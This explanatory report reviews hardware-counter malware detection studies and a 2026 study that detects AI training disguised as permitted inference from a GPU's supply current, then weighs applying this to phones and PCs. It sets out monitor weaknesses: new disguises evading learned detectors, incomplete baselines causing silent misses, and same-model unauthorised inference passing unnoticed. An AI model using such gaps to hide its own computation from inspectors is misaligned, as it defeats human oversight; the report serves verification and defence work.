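A miner is unusually easy to detect because it has to do a lot of computation to be worth running, while other malware may do very little. Many researchers have tried to detect other malware with hardware performance counters, which are CPU registers that count events such as completed instructions, failed cache lookups and wrong guesses about which instruction comes next. A modern CPU can count more than 100 types of event, but only a few at a time, typically four on Intel chips and six on AMD chips.

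*On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Abolhasani Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2026; work first presented at a conference in 2024) measured how much this limit matters. On equal numbers of harmless and malicious samples, where guessing would score 50%, one neural network classified 82% correctly using 16 counters and 77% using two. The researchers ran the programs in an isolated container on Linux and described no competing load, so the result is for a quiet machine.

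The best-known criticism of this approach is *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware: Myth or Fact?* (Zhou, Gupta and colleagues, 2018). It argues that earlier researchers had made the task too easy, often by testing detectors on the same programs they had used for training. Real detectors have to recognise malware that nobody has seen before.

Researchers ran 962 harmless programs and 962 malicious ones on Windows 7, running each program 32 times for one minute. They then trained and tested six types of detector in two ways. In the easy version, recordings of the same program could appear in both the training and test data, while in the realistic version, the detectors were tested only on programs that weren't in their training data.

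The best detector, a random forest, caught 83% of malicious samples in the easy version and 78% in the realistic one. A neural network's detection rate fell from 75% to 22%. Judging by its results, the random forest flagged about 15% of harmless samples. At that rate, it would flag about 190 of the 1,323 program files in a standard Windows 7 installation.

Zhou and colleagues next added ransomware, which encrypts files and demands money for the key, to the text editor Notepad++. The altered editor encrypted one picture every five seconds. Five of the six detectors missed the ransomware completely. About half of the sixth detector's alarms were for the unaltered editor, so it did no better than guessing. The editor's own activity masked the small changes the ransomware made to the counts.

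They also argued more generally that an owner encrypting files for privacy and ransomware encrypting them for extortion can perform the same operations on the same files. The two differ in who holds the key, which processor counters don't measure. Wanted and unwanted inference can be just as similar.

The experiment had no deliberate background load, and Zhou and colleagues tied each program to one CPU core to reduce interference. *A Tale of Unrealized Hope* (2023) explains that the counters do not distinguish between programs by themselves, so a reading can include events from other programs unless software filters them out. Results would probably be worse on a busy laptop. In a follow-up, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021) wrote that many later researchers had avoided the mistakes they described, so their criticism applies less to newer work.

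An older experiment has some of the most realistic background activity. In *EMMA*, Kazdagli, Huang and colleagues (2016) recorded people using nine Android apps, including Angry Birds, Firefox and Google Maps. They added 66 variants of malicious code to each app, making 594 malicious apps, and replayed the recorded taps and swipes while the malicious code ran. Earlier tests had often left the harmless apps idle. This made those detectors seem better than they were, because almost any computation looks suspicious next to an idle app.

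Kazdagli and colleagues' main detector caught nearly all the malicious activity in Angry Birds, 84% in the CNN news app and about 80% in Amazon's shopping app, with a false alarm rate of about 20%. It made a decision every 1.5 seconds, so that rate would mean about eight false alarms a minute in ordinary use. The researchers intended the detector only as a first filter, which would send suspicious recordings to a server for closer analysis.

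Two of their apps provide rare experimental evidence that the predictability of routine activity can matter more than its amount. A radio app carried out about four times as many instructions per minute as a medical questionnaire app, but malicious activity was easier to detect in the radio app because its own activity was regular, while the medical app worked in short bursts. A heavy load could still be a problem, as a second detector did worst on several of the most demanding apps, including a zombie game.

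### Hidden training on a data-centre GPU

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) is the closest test of AI work hidden in other AI work. As in the case described earlier, an outside inspector wants to check that a data centre is running only the AI work it has declared. The inspector does not trust the data centre's software, so the measurement comes from a probe clamped to the cable that supplies most of the GPU's power.

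Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of electrical current on one Nvidia H200, at about 200,000 readings a second. The permitted activities were reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle, while training was prohibited, including training disguised in five ways. All the AI work used a small language model with 168 million parameters.

The detector works in four steps:

1. It divides the recording into five-second windows and describes each one with 25 numbers. These cover the pattern of the current, not its overall size, so a higher average current does not in itself count as suspicious.
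2. It scores how much each window differs from earlier recordings of permitted work. It never learns from examples of training.
3. It flags any window that scores above a threshold. Kimpson set the threshold using separate recordings of permitted work, so that 5% of their windows scored above it.
4. It starts a new window every second, and raises an alarm when it has flagged three of the last five.

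The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing each kind of disguised training. Kimpson then ran it continuously on recordings from another day, which contained 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted inference. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and the detector caught all of them. An alarm was already active when 47 of them began, and the median delay for the other 141 was 3.0 seconds.

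The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted use, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. In the other 28.5 minutes, the GPU generated text and the detector raised no false alarms. This test is too short to rule out a true rate as high as about six false alarms an hour, or 150 a day, during text generation. The main gap in the evidence for busy machines is that the detector had very little permitted work to mistake for training.

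Detectors that learn from examples of AI training can miss it when the disguise is new. Kimpson describes two earlier detectors, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and one by Rahman and Tajdari, that were 97–98% accurate in their main tests but caught as little as 43% of training under some unfamiliar disguises. Kimpson tested a detector that learns only from permitted work, so it does not rely on a list of disguises, but the test left out the disguise that had worked best against the earlier detectors, and nobody adjusted the other disguises to defeat the new one.

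The method also depends on a clean and complete record of permitted work. When the record left out idling, the alarm stayed on for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time, which made the mistake obvious. Other gaps or contamination could make the detector miss hidden training without raising any false alarms, so an inspector would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors supervise the recording, spread it over several days and regularly check that the detector still catches known training. Spreading it out matters even if everyone is honest, because a detector using a record of only a few minutes of text generation wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

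### What carries over to phones and PCs

Kimpson's result shows that a pattern can reveal extra work that the total load would not. Using the same method on a phone or PC would be much harder:

| | Kimpson's test | Ordinary phone or PC |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A probe on one GPU's power cable | Usually software readings, or power use for the whole device |
| Permitted work | Three kinds, using one model | Anything the owner installs or runs |
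| Work to detect | Training | Probably inference |
| Record of normal work | Made on a GPU known to be running only permitted work | Often made on a device that nobody has checked |

Unlike many desktop graphics cards, an NPU usually has no power cable of its own for an owner to clamp a probe around, because it is part of the main chip. On some devices, software can read each processor's power use separately, as PowerBench does, but readings taken much less often would miss the fine detail in Kimpson's recordings, and malware could falsify them.

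A short list of permitted work is even harder to reproduce. Kimpson's detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran non-AI work that was not on the list. These alarms were correct, because the data centre had not declared that work. On a home PC, the same rule would raise an alarm whenever the owner started a new game or edited a video. To prevent this, somebody would have to record every program the owner might use and update the recordings after each installation.

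The target also differs, because the program that answers strangers' queries at night would be doing inference instead of training. The owner's AI agent would be doing inference too. A detector might tell the two apart if they used different models, because a larger model takes longer to fetch from memory for each output token, so its activity should repeat more slowly.

If unauthorised work used the same model as the permitted work, that difference between them would disappear. Kimpson's detector accepted over 99% of the windows in which the GPU generated text with the permitted model. It received no information about who had requested the text, so it would presumably accept a stranger's query too. In that case, records of network traffic or of which program made the request would be more useful.

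A clean record would also be hard to get, since a new laptop is busy indexing and an older one may already have unauthorised software. A manufacturer could instead make the record on a clean machine of the same model. Ning and colleagues' results give some support for this. When they trained their miner detector on one PC and used it on another of the same model, detection fell only from 99% to 96%. But their PCs ran a small set of chosen programs, and two people's laptops may have little software in common.

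False alarms would be a bigger problem across many devices. One false alarm every 8.8 hours is about 2.7 a day, which an inspector could investigate if they all came from a single GPU. At the same rate, a million laptops would produce 2.7 million a day.

The method would probably work best on devices with few permitted jobs, such as identical classroom PCs, or when a device has little to do. At three in the morning, a laptop's permitted jobs might be only idling and indexing, a list about as short as Kimpson's. A language model answering queries at that hour could have a recognisable pattern even if it used little power. If the owner also runs an AI agent overnight, the permitted list has to include inference, and the detector loses most of that advantage.
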